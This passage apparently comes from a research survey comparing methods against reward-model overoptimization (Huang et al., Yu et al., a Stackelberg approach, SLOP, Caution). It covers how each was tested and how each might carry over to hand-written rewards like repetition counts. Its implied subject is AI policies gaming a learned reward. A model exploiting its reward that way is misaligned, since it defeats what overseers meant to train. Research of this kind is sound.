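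Huang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and the Stackelberg researchers all tested their methods on learned reward models. The Stackelberg researchers also measured repetition and closeness to the prompt, which stayed about the same, but neither was part of the reward. The SLOP tests used artificial proxies and language models' probabilities. Caution relies on the reward model's hidden states, so it would need changes to work with a hand-written formula.

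SLOP would be the easiest method to transfer, because a repetition count or a similarity score can serve as one of its scorers. Calibrating it on See and colleagues' chatbot ratings would probably have set the relatedness weight close to zero, since no weight they tested did better than leaving that reward out.
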